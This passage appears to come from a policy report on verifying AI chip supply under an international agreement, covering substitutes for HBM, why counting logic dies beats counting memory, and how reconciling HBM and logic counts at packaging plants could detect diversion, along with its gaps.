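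Some companies put fast memory on the logic die itself. MIRI's *Summary* says that chips specialized for inference, such as Groq's, would probably be inefficient at pretraining if they worked at all, but that a determined state might use them anyway. Cerebras, whose chip takes up a whole wafer, used its own machines to train Cerebras-GPT, a family of models with up to 13 billion parameters that it released in 2023. It kept the weights in separate memory outside the chip. The models show that such hardware can be used for pretraining, but they are small by current standards.

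Of the substitutes for the newest HBM, older HBM has by far the best record in training large models. Megatron-Turing, a model with 530 billion parameters, was trained on A100s with HBM2E. An A100 has about an eighth of a B200's 16-bit speed, mostly because its logic is older, so a developer would need about eight times as many A100s as B200s to train a model in the same time. A register that covered only the newest HBM would miss hardware that developers have already used to train very large models.

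Inspectors could not realistically count the GDDR and LPDDR that can substitute for HBM, because both go into enormous numbers of graphics cards, phones and laptops. Inspectors would have to identify accelerators that use these memories by their logic dies instead. Counting logic dies also covers on-chip memory, which is part of the die. Logic is therefore the better choice if an agreement can count only one component.

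### Counting both at the packaging plant

An agreement could count both HBM and logic chips at the plant that puts them in the same package. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC dominates this step, and no alternative has comparable scale or yield. Most of TSMC's capacity for this kind of packaging already serves AI. Epoch AI's estimates of the four US designers' share range from 80–85% after TSMC's expansion to over 90% for 2025 as a whole.

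Suppose a plant starts 1,040,000 B200-type packages and finishes a million. It should have received 2,080,000 logic dies and 8,320,000 HBM stacks, and it should have 40,000 failed packages. If the memory makers' records show that they shipped 8,400,000 stacks to the plant, 80,000 are missing. A thief trying to build complete accelerators from missing parts would have to falsify the accounts for both components, which come from different companies and often from different countries.

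Comparing the two counts would not reveal that the plant had hidden 10,000 good packages by reporting them as failures. The missing logic dies and memory stacks would be in the expected proportion, so both balances would still close. Inspectors would have to examine the packages reported as failures and watch them being destroyed.

A packaging count also covers only the plants that inspectors can enter. Huawei's accelerators are the clearest gap, since China could package its own logic with its own memory. Separate checks would be needed for Rubin CPX and other chips in conventional packages, and for any accelerator using the new HBM variant that has no silicon interposer. Inspectors would have to track the logic dies for these chips from the plant that made them, whatever memory they use.
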